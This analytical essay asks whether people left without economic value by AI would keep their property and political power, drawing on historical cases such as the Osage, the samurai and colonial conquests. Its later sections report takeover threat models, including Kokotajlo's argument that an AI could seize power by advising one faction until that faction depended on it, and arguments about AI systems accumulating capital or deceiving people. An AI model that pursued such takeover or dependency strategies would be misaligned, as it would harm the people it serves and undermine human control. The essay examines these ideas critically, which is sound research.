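The Osage Nation in Oklahoma shows that owning a valuable resource can make people rich without protecting them. When Congress divided the Osage reservation in 1906, the nation kept its mineral rights in common. Oil then made its roughly 2,000 members some of the richest people in the world, with more than $30 million in income in 1923 alone. But the US government made many of them accept guardians, usually local white men, who controlled their spending and often stole from them. At least two dozen Osage were murdered, in several cases by people who wanted to inherit their shares of the oil money.

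The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has much more bargaining power than a township because it has energy, its own government and a lot of money to invest. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build the 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a company controlled by the UAE president's brother, is building it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the agreement reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

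In return, the UAE would get access to advanced Nvidia chips, perhaps up to 500,000 a year, according to press reports cited in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It must also invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Funds in the region are discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

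The UAE is therefore using its oil wealth to become an AI owner, which would protect it better than waiting for land and energy to become scarce. But it still needs American permission for the chips, and data centres on its territory are exposed to attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there. Emirati officials now plan to spread the Abu Dhabi project over several sites and may put parts of it underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

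### The resource curse

Countries rich in natural resources have often failed to make their people rich, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, considers Nigeria perhaps the most dramatic example. Its oil revenue per person rose from $33 in 1965 to $325 in 2000, but average income barely changed. Between 1970 and 2000, the share of Nigerians living on less than $1 a day rose from 26% to almost 70%.

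Part of the explanation is that oil exports raise the value of a country's currency, so its farmers and factories find it harder to sell abroad. Oil prices also swing widely, and governments tend to spend too much in good years and make painful cuts in bad ones. The money usually comes from a few wells or mines, which a small group can control. A ruler with oil revenue also has less need to tax people, and so less need to listen to them or educate them. *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil in this last respect.

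The statistical evidence is mixed. In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries with large resource exports relative to their GDP tended to grow more slowly in the two decades after those exports were measured. But that ratio partly reflects how poor a country is to begin with. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and one produces $90 billion of other goods while the other produces only $10 billion. Oil makes up 10% of the first economy and 50% of the second. The second may be poor because of war or bad government, but the statistics would make oil look like the cause.

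Other evidence points to a benefit. Investment rises after the discovery of a major oil field, and growth picks up once production starts. Daw (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, re-examines the relationship between the two, adding factors such as institutions and inequality, and reports results ranging from a strong curse to a strong blessing.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes democracy less likely. The political scientist Michael Ross found that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. The UAE shows that a government can make its citizens rich without letting them choose their rulers.

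Venables (2016) argues in *Using Natural Resources for Development* that no single explanation fits every failure to turn natural resources into development. A government has to attract companies to extract the resource, tax them, and then save or invest the money well. Each stage requires competence and foresight, and the prospect of easy money can weaken the institutions that provide them.

Norway is the usual example of success, but it was already a rich democracy when it found oil. Botswana, by contrast, was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, a year before the discovery of its first big diamond deposit. The government took mineral rights from individual tribes, acquired half of the main mining company and collected most of the profits through taxes, royalties and dividends. It spent much of the money on roads, schools and clinics. For three decades,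 income per head grew about as fast as anywhere in the world.

Botswana's success did not protect everyone there. In 2002 the government moved San hunter-gatherers off a game reserve that contained diamonds, though it denied that diamonds were the reason. The country's High Court later ruled that the government had acted unlawfully.

Diamonds have also become a less reliable source of income. Botswana's economy shrank in 2024 as demand for its diamonds fell, partly because factories now make cheap artificial ones. *The Future of Natural Resources and Development* warns that oil and coal exporters could have a similar problem if the world uses less fossil fuel. Countries with minerals for renewable energy could gain from the same change. A resource protects its owners only as long as nobody invents a good substitute, and AI could speed up the search for substitutes.

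### Unclaimed resources at sea and in space

AI owners could also look for resources that nobody owns yet. In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that a leading country could seize resources on the high seas and especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. He estimates that output could grow a billionfold if a country could collect all the energy the Sun emits and had enough raw materials to use it.

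Taking resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 25% of the Earth's resources but produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once technological progress reaches its limits and other countries catch up, the leader's share of output falls back towards 25%. But if the leader first takes 90% of the resources in the solar system, and these are worth 1,000 times as much as the Earth's, it keeps about 90% of output even after everyone has the same technology.

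Davidson is less sure that a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others saw the danger and tried to stop it from taking more. To get more than that, it would need an advantage from arriving first or a believable promise to leave other countries alone. He considers a winner-takes-all race plausible but does not try to settle the question.

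Energy and minerals from space would also make many resources on Earth less scarce. This could reduce the rents that people hoped to live on, but it would give AI owners less reason to want those people's land. Trammell and Patel add that AI owners might put factories and computers in orbit or in international waters, where no single country could tax them.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, limits what a leader could lawfully do. No country may make the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space its territory, whether by claiming sovereignty or by using or occupying it. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Companies acting on their own are also bound by these limits, because each government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space.

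The treaty does not clearly settle who owns minerals that a company digs up. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens keep and sell what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the UAE and Japan later passed similar laws. These countries hold that a company can own the ore without owning the asteroid, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of humanity, but no major space power has ratified it.

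The treaty also does not limit how much one country may take or require it to share the proceeds. A country that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could say it was only using sunlight, even if it left almost none for anyone else. Other countries could argue that this amounted to appropriation, but no international body has the power to take the collectors down.

Rules for the deep seabed are stricter, because most countries have agreed that its minerals belong to humanity and that an international authority must license mining. The United States never joined that agreement, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine there anyway. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice.

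## Would the rights of people who are no longer needed be respected?

Rents, dividends and pensions support people only while someone enforces their right to be paid. In their essay, Trammell and Patel describe heirs and shareholders in a fully automated economy, and mostly assume without saying so that property law would still protect them.

Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it odd to imagine AI gaining such extraordinary abilities while people still control it and property law stays as it was in 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control. If they kept control and AI made goods abundant, he expects their ideas about property would change considerably.

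Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel themselves call for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as a mild way of failing to respect private property. He also expects that if the law let AI systems own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital. They might then take what people still had while respecting one another's property.

These objections are mainly about AI systems, but the last one also applies to the people who own AI. These owners could keep strict property law among themselves and stop enforcing it for everyone else.

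### Why AI owners might protect everyone's property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people's property could be safe even after their work had lost all its value. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, according to a podcast interview with him (AXRP, *48*, 2026).

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main deterrent is that people everywhere would fear being next, and many would stop working and investing. His example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants'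 crops. The economy collapsed, partly because of war, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

Assadi is writing about AI systems that own property, but human AI owners would also worry that if they seized other people's wealth, their own could be seized next. The more other people own, the less this worry protects them. Suppose the AI owners hold 95% of all wealth. Seizing the remaining 5% would make them about 5% richer, so it would not be worth doing if it also gave each of them more than a 5% chance of losing everything later. If everyone else held half of all wealth, a seizure would double the owners' fortunes, and only a chance of ruin above 50% would deter them.

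Other writers reach similar conclusions about AI systems. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AI systems with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people. Patel thinks, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, that AI systems will probably obey existing laws only if it is in their interest. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should have contract and property rights, so that humans and AI systems gain more from trade than from violence. Assadi objects that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. His own argument does not need this assumption, so it still applies to people who live entirely on investments.

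The argument that the rule of law would protect people who are no longer needed assumes that seizing one group's property would frighten other owners. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that societies have often upheld property law among themselves while ignoring the property of people from other cultures. American settlers trusted their own deeds while Native nations lost most of their land. In the 1530s Henry VIII took the estates of England's monasteries, perhaps a quarter of the country's cultivated land, and sold much of it to landowners who then had a strong interest in defending their new titles. In both cases the victims were distinct enough from other owners that those owners did not expect to be next.

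Assadi answers that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal families that predated British rule kept their lands until 1948. He thinks the United States harmed itself by removing the Cherokee, because other Native nations then had less reason to trust its offers. His closest example of a total seizure that benefited the conquerors is British settlement in Tasmania, where settlers killed many Aboriginal people and the government moved the survivors to a remote settlement. He says there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. But a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the survivors in the early 1830s and persuaded them to leave by making promises that the government did not keep.

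Assadi concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly, outside existing law. He expects AI to enter the economy gradually, and puts the chance of a very rapid burst of AI improvement at 5% to 10%. On this reasoning, people who share courts and companies with AI owners are safer than people in other countries. But sharing courts is not always enough protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in favour of the Cherokee in 1832, but the army later forced them off their land.

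### How Japan ended the samurai's stipends

A group can also lose its income through a series of lawful steps. Japan's samurai and their families made up 5% or 6% of a population of about 30 million. Their lords paid them hereditary stipends, measured in rice, originally in return for military service. When the Meiji government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it took over paying the stipends, which took up as much as half of state revenue, according to the wiki Samurai Archives. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

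The government had already cut stipends nearly to subsistence level in the domains it had defeated. According to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*, in December 1873 it let samurai with small stipends exchange them for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8% interest. Almost 95,000 accepted over the next three years. The government extended the offer to all samurai in 1874 and made the exchange compulsory in 1876.

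| Former stipend | Value of bonds received | Interest rate | Yearly interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 years' income | 5% | 25% to 38% |
| Less than 1,000 yen | Up to 14 years' income | Up to 7% | Up to 98% |

The poorest samurai nominally kept most of their income, but many had been receiving very little. The bonds also paid a fixed number of yen, and the price of rice had roughly doubled by 1880.

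Basco and Tang (2018), in *The Samurai Bond*, describe the exchange as universal, compulsory and resisted. Several groups of samurai rebelled, and the new conscript army defeated the largest rebellion in 1877. But some samurai supported the reform. One of them, Abei Iwane, complained in 1874 that local officials would not let him give up his stipend. He thought living on unearned income was unfair to other Japanese and bad for the samurai. Only 10% to 20% of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends.

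The men who ended the stipends were mostly samurai themselves, which may help explain why they paid compensation. They also had reason to fear a revolt by hundreds of thousands of trained fighters. The compensation came to nearly a third of Japan's national income.

### How the Osage lost control of their oil money

The Osage kept legal title to the oil under their reservation. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal and inheritable share of the income. But in 1921 Congress required many Osage to have a guardian unless officials certified that they could manage their own affairs. Whether they had to have one depended largely on how much Native ancestry they had. The law also limited most adults under these restrictions to $4,000 a year of their own money.

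Oklahoma's county courts appointed the guardians, many of whom were businessmen or lawyers. Some bought goods for the Osage from their own shops at inflated prices. A government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million by 1925.

The rules of inheritance gave others a motive for murder. Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, was married to a nephew of William Hale, a powerful local rancher. Between 1921 and 1923, killers shot one of her sisters and killed another by blowing up her house, and her mother died of suspected poisoning. Their headrights, or shares of the oil money, passed largely to Burkhart, which brought them closer to Hale's family. Hale went to prison for the murder of another Osage, Henry Roan. In 1925 Congress barred most people without Osage ancestry from inheriting headrights from people who were at least half Osage. The Osage Nation still owns the minerals,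 but outsiders hold about a quarter of the headrights.

Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* distinguishes between receiving income from capital and controlling the capital. Many Osage had a right to the income but could not decide how to use it. A government that sent everyone a share of AI profits could put people in a similar position. The government could even justify appointing guardians on the grounds that AI made better financial decisions than people. Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel overlook this gap in ability.

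### Claims that governments honoured or restored

Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend large sums on them. In 1960 the US Supreme Court held that Americans have no property right to their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them. It rarely does, because many pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect this kind of support to expand after full automation. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. They compare humanity's future to that of Qatar's citizens, who make up only about 6% of the country's workforce. Those citizens can retire at 50, and their minimum pension is more than $5,700 a month.

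Qatar shows that a ruler may support citizens whose work he hardly needs. But the migrants who do most of the country's work cannot get most of that support. People in countries that own little AI might likewise have no claim on the welfare systems of countries that own a lot.

European aristocrats lost much of their power during industrialisation, but many stayed rich, and those who invested in industry did especially well. Barnett argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that people could lose influence to AI in the same peaceful way, because most of the new wealth would not come at their expense. Russian nobles, however, lost their estates in the revolution of 1917.

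India's princes gave up their states after independence in exchange for annual payments, which the constitution guaranteed. In 1970 the Supreme Court blocked the government's first attempt to end the payments, so in 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish them. They were a tiny part of the national budget, which shows that a promise can be broken even when it costs little to keep.

Some groups have recovered part of what they lost. In 1971 Congress gave Alaska Natives $962.5 million and title to about 44 million acres, roughly 12% of the state, in exchange for their claims to the rest. Oil companies had found a huge oilfield in northern Alaska three years earlier and could not build a pipeline until these claims were settled. Corporations owned by Alaska Natives received the land, and Congress restricted the sale of shares in them. This avoided the quick sales to outsiders that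 had followed allotment.

New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to examine breaches of the 1840 treaty, and in 1985 let it hear claims about breaches since 1840. In 1987 a court stopped the government from transferring public land to state-owned companies without protecting Māori claims, which gave the government a reason to negotiate. The tribal groups Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu each settled for NZ$170 million in the 1990s, but common estimates put such settlements at 1% or 2% of the value of what Māori lost.

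The claimants who did best could still stop something that others wanted. Alaska Natives could delay a pipeline, Māori could obstruct land transfers, and pensioners could vote governments out. The samurai and the Indian princes had lost their armies, had too few votes or none, and drew their income directly from the state, so ending those payments saved the treasury money. The Osage owned something valuable, but the local courts that should have protected them answered to people who profited from the guardianships.

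These few well-known cases cannot show how often promises are kept, but they suggest that legal title protects people best when they also have some other form of power. After full automation, most people could no longer strike, so they would depend more on their votes.

### Why did elites share political power?

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that 19th-century elites gave poorer people the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but people had reason to expect the payments to stop once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote made redistribution harder to reverse.

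In a simplified version of their model, a poor household has an income of 30. A revolution would raise it to 50, even after the damage it caused, and democracy would raise it to 60 through taxes on the rich. When people are ready to revolt, the elite can raise the household's income to 60 without giving up power, but the income falls back to 30 when the threat passes.

If the threat of revolt returns in half of all years, the household can expect 45 on average, and would do better to revolt unless the elite give it the vote. If the threat returns in three years out of four, the average is 52.5, so payments are enough to prevent a revolt. Strong workers' movements, which can threaten revolt more often, can therefore make the elite less likely to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, introduced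 a welfare state.

If AI-controlled police and weapons reduced the household's income after a revolt to 20, the household would be better off keeping the 30 it already had. The threat of revolt would disappear, and in this model the elite would offer neither payments nor votes.

The timing of reforms gives the theory some support. After the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, governments in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. In England and Wales, the Gini coefficient for income rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901, after Britain extended the vote in 1867 and 1884. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably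 contributed too, especially to votes for women.

In *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Garfinkel adds workers' economic usefulness to this account. Landowners in farming societies had much to fear from democracy, because voters could divide up their estates without greatly reducing the harvest. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also gained from some of the spending voters wanted, such as schools that taught their future workers. Meanwhile, workers in cities could gather in large crowds, mass armies gave ordinary men weapons and training, and strikes could disrupt long supply chains.

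### Would AI remove those reasons?

Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse most of these changes. Employers would not need educated workers, strikes would be pointless, and machines could suppress protests. Redistribution would also be less disruptive, so poor voters might demand more of it and the rich would have more to lose. He thinks there is roughly a four-in-five chance that democracy will be substantially less common in 1,000 years, if people and states still exist.

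Part of Garfinkel's case is that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, while democracy has been spreading for only about 200. One commenter replied that at least some trends that had lasted two centuries went on to last much longer. The commenter would stay closer to even odds until someone has counted how often such trends reverse. Garfinkel welcomed the suggestion.

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model assumes that elites cannot take votes back. They drop this assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), where the rich may respond to redistribution with a coup. The later model is more relevant to AI, because the main question for existing democracies is whether citizens would lose the vote. Boix argues in *AI and democracy* that democracy is possible only when people can accept losing an election. If one election could decide who received most of the world's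 income, AI owners might find a loss much harder to accept.

Trammell and Patel draw the opposite conclusion from the ease of redistribution. Taxes today have to leave people a reason to work hard and start businesses, but machines would work without those incentives. Voters could therefore redistribute much more, as long as capital did not move abroad. Trammell and Patel assume that democracy lasts, so they do not explain why AI owners would let it last, which is Garfinkel's concern.

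Barnett and colleagues think the rich have less political power than many people suppose. If the rich could control governments, they would presumably have abolished progressive income taxes and cut welfare long ago. This is reasonable evidence about present-day democracies, but it comes from a time when the rich still needed workers.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects existing institutions to cope fairly well at first and then slowly decay. Most people support welfare partly because they also work for a living and can imagine losing their jobs. A small group of owners who no longer shared this experience might come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Leicht cites American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that useful payments can be cut even when they cost little. By the time people noticed the decay, they might be unable to reverse it.

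Leicht also acknowledges evidence against the view that rights depend only on power. Welfare spending kept growing after governments replaced mass armies with smaller professional forces, even though this change should have weakened ordinary people's bargaining position. Either their work still gave them enough power, or habits and shared values matter more than Garfinkel's argument suggests.

### Can people keep power by being able to destroy?

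*Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (irvingwb, 2026) reports that Acemoglu now wants developers to make workers more valuable, for example with tools that help electricians find faults in complicated power grids. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep the economy dependent on human labour for ever would be hopeless. They argue that people can have power because production needs them, or because they can cause enough destruction to make others listen. AI might spread the second kind of power widely by making it easier to create biological weapons.

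One proposal is for societies to deliberately preserve enough shared power for ordinary people to demand a say in laws and the distribution of resources, without giving them the power to cause a global catastrophe. This would be similar to how many people now go to the gym to stay fit, when physical work used to keep them fit.

The power to cause mass harm would be a dangerous substitute for votes or strikes. A strike needs thousands of people to agree, and they can end it when they get a better offer, whereas one person could release a virus and nobody could undo it. If everyone had the means to do this and one person in a million were willing, there would be about 8,000 potential attackers among 8 billion people. Most threats to release an engineered virus would also lack credibility, because the disease could kill the people making the threat.

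AI owners would also try to take this power away. Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz cites, expects humans' share of useful military power to fall to nothing along with their share of capital, so threats would stop working. His argument is about AI systems, but a small group of AI owners with automated surveillance and defences could have a similar advantage over everyone else. A country with nuclear weapons might do better, although North Korea's weapons protect its government without giving its citizens a say in how they are ruled.

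### Does efficient trade make people easier to dominate?

In March 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that economic reasoning tends to neglect autonomy, by which he means roughly a group's ability to survive and pursue its plans even when others are hostile. Trade can make a group richer while leaving it unable to manage without its partners. His example is American companies moving factories abroad to save money, which left even military supply chains dependent on China. The savings were easy to measure, but the loss of autonomy would matter most in a conflict.

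Ngo sees the same problem in taxes on the value of land, which many economists favour because they do not discourage people from working or building. Suppose a religious community sells $20,000 worth of goods a year and pays a quarter of that, $5,000, in income tax. If it grew its own food and sold nothing, it would owe no income tax, but a land tax of $5,000 would still be due. If demand from AI owners raised the land's value tenfold, the land tax would rise to $50,000, and the community would have to earn much more from outsiders or leave.

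He also argues that some commitments work only if people refuse to put a price on them. A country may defend a distant territory at a cost far above its economic value, because giving it up would encourage other attacks. On this view, a group that will sell any of its land, courts or votes for a good enough price may no longer be able to protect the rest.

Several commenters replied that economists already study much of this. Game theory covers threats and commitments, and the 2024 Nobel prize in economics went to research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. Ngo accepted that economists discuss these subjects, but thought their formal models still left out important parts. Another commenter argued that a government can preserve essential factories more cheaply with subsidies than with tariffs, so a country can keep some independence without giving up trade. A rich country can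 do this, but a poor one might not be able to afford its own chips, power stations and AI.

The best objection to his land tax example is that owners' autonomy can come at other people's expense. Many people cannot afford any land, while some owners leave theirs unused. One commenter proposed sharing the revenue equally, so that everyone received enough to pay the tax on a plot of average value. That would help people who own no land, and a community on ordinary land could stay. A community on land that owners of AI especially wanted might still have to move, and both communities would depend on a payment that a later government could end.

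## How far do the historical cases carry over to AI?

Few of the peoples Europeans colonised could vote or sue in the colonising country, so their history may be a poor guide to what AI owners will do. Kokotajlo and Carvalho have nevertheless compared AI with colonisation at length. Kokotajlo asks how small a lead is enough for conquest, while Carvalho focuses more on what happens to people once their skills and customs are no longer useful.

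### Three small armies

Kokotajlo argued that taking over the world does not require first having more power than everyone else combined. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. The figures below come from his essay, Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* and Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

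| Commander and battle | European soldiers | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés at Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 | 75,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Pizarro at Cajamarca, 1532 | 167 or 168 | None | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Albuquerque at Malacca, 1511 | About 1,000 | Some | Nearly 20 times as many |

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out and killed many of his men, but he came back with a much larger army of local allies, many of them from the rival city of Tlaxcala.

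Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He thinks 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. The Spaniards also had experience from conquering the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out for Peru. The Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs, and their emperor walked into an ambush much like the one that had worked in Mexico.

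In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A small force wins a battle, the victory attracts allies, and the allies help win the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled with each alliance would reach 64,000 after seven. He concludes that an AI system could take over without godlike weapons, by advising one group of people so well that they defeated everyone else and came to depend on it.

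The same reasoning applies to a company that owns AI. It could offer better drones or intelligence to one side in a conflict without needing an army of its own. The company's allies might regret the arrangement. The Spaniards broke their treaties and eventually ruled the people who had helped them, though they treated the Tlaxcalans better than most.

### Did disease do the work?

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Cook's *Born to die* (1998) makes the strongest case for this view, arguing that Europeans conquered the Americas through disease, not military force. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520 and killed the new emperor a few months before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic killed the Inca ruler, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. News of the final victory in that war arrived the day Pizarro reached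 Cajamarca, according to Fourie's *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?*. The winner's best troops and generals were far away.

Kokotajlo first accepted part of the objection and said his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew this after reading three long histories. In a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he points out that Cortés controlled the Aztec capital for months before smallpox arrived. The city rebelled after Spaniards massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, which they could have avoided doing. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%.

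That supports the argument only modestly. If the true figure were 15%, about six out of seven such expeditions would fail without an epidemic, and few people would treat the one that succeeded as proof that small forces can conquer empires.

Hoffman, an economic historian, agrees that disease alone does not explain the conquests. Enough Aztec warriors survived the epidemic to resist for three months. The population might also have recovered if the Spaniards had not driven people from their homes and forced them to work elsewhere, so some of the deaths resulted from the conquest rather than causing it. Hoffman also doubts that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro did. Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity as the Spaniards, so disease cannot explain why the conquerors were European.

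Hoffman gives much more credit to technology than Kokotajlo does, but he defines it more broadly. His definition includes tactics, training, discipline and supply as well as weapons, much as a study of computers has to include software. The two writers disagree less than they seem to, because Hoffman counts as technology much of what Kokotajlo calls skill and experience. More than half of Pizarro's men, for example, had probably fought Native Americans before.

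In the Caltech interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman says Europe got ahead because its rulers taxed heavily, spent huge sums fighting one another, and copied any neighbour who built a better gun or ship. By 1800 Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land, including Europe itself, although industrialisation had barely begun outside Britain. By 1914 they controlled or had once controlled 84%.

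Even if competing AI companies copy one another, together they could gain a lasting lead over everyone else. European states copied one another constantly, so none of them stayed far ahead of the others for long, but together they pulled far ahead of most of the world.

### How often did small forces win?

In his essay, Kokotajlo rejects the idea that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes. But the historian Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, quoted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Francisco de Montejo's early attempts to conquer Yucatan failed, as did early campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca and an expedition into the Amazon. In his talk, Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas and starved, but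 he points out that the Americas had no other empires as large as the two that fell.

Restall attributes most of the outcome to disease, divisions among Native peoples and steel swords. He thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Guns mattered little, because they were slow to load and the powder got wet. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* finds Restall less convincing when he plays down other Spanish weapons, and Kokotajlo ranks horses and armour above swords. But none of these writers thinks a thousand Spaniards could have taken Tenochtitlan alone, and Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took it. According to Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall sees the conquest in many respects as a civil war between Native peoples.

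Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's strongest example, because his opponents had cannons and were immune to the same diseases as the Portuguese. Yet he conquered much less, taking ports, mainly Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, and leaving the large Asian states intact. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) contrast this with Pizarro's destruction of the Inca empire. In their view, the artillery fortress was the one European asset that worked everywhere, because it let a small garrison hold what it already had. In 1568 the Portuguese fort at Malacca survived a siege by a force ten times the size of its garrison.

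*Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) finds that the Portuguese advantage was mostly at sea and mostly gone after a few decades. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese in 1522. In 1547 a Portuguese governor landed 1,800 men to fight about 5,000 soldiers of the sultan of Gujarat, but turned back when he realised that the enemy was drawing him away from his boats.

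Guns also spread quickly. In 1546 a Portuguese official counted more than 130 smuggled cannons in the kingdoms around Cochin, all marked with the Portuguese royal arms. The political scientist J.C. Sharman argues that Asian states usually closed such gaps soon after they opened, according to the review *J.C. Sharman, Empires of the Weak*.

Some of the famous numbers are also wrong. Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about 100 of their countrymen held off 80,000 attackers at Cochin in 1504, or 800 to one. De Jesus puts the attackers at no more than 5,000 and the Portuguese at about 130, or at most about 38 to one. The Portuguese also had Cochin's small army on their side.

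Kokotajlo's cases therefore support a narrower claim than he makes, namely that a small force with better weapons and more experience can start a takeover if it finds a divided society and recruits a large part of it. For AI owners, the exact size of their lead may matter less than whether other people are willing to join them.

### Carvalho's three mechanisms

Carvalho focuses less on battles than on their aftermath. Colonial governments confiscated Indigenous land, took children from their families, and suppressed religious ceremonies, hunting, fishing and traditional leadership. Young people lost the adults they would have learned from. Many communities could then neither maintain their old way of life nor join the new economy. He thinks AI could do something similar to most of humanity, and describes three mechanisms.

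**Economic concentration.** Governments that fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, lend them money and protect them. Cheap finance lets these companies buy power stations, chipmakers and logistics firms. Other businesses then align themselves with the AI companies to benefit from the lighter rules.

Customers also become dependent. Suppose a firm pays its accountants $10 million a year and replaces them with an AI service that costs $2 million. Once the accountants have left, rebuilding the department would cost $12 million a year. The AI supplier can then raise its price to almost $12 million, and the firm will pay. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho adds that a supplier could refuse to serve an entire country, which would work like a national strike.

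The supplier can do this only if the firm has no other good AI to switch to. Carvalho accepts that cheap, widely available AI would greatly reduce the danger, and he thought this had become more likely after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Most evidence since then supports this view, as anyone can now download models only a few months behind the best. But he also warns that governments could ban open models for security reasons and so give the leading companies the monopoly they lack.

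A medieval lord was far richer than his peasants, but he depended on them to grow his food and on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. Owners of capable robots might not depend on anyone. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays wages and buys what it wants, and the government taxes each step. If it converted the factory to make household robots, and the robots produced the family's food and clothes, it would buy and sell very little, and the government would have few transactions left to tax.

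This version is hard to believe in full, because the robots would need chips, which one family could not make at home. Even if rich families traded only with one another, as Carvalho suggests they might, a government could still see their factories and land and tax those directly. It would need the power to collect, though, and Carvalho expects owners to have less reason to put up with democratic government once they no longer depend on workers. That could happen without a monopoly, so cheap AI would not prevent it.

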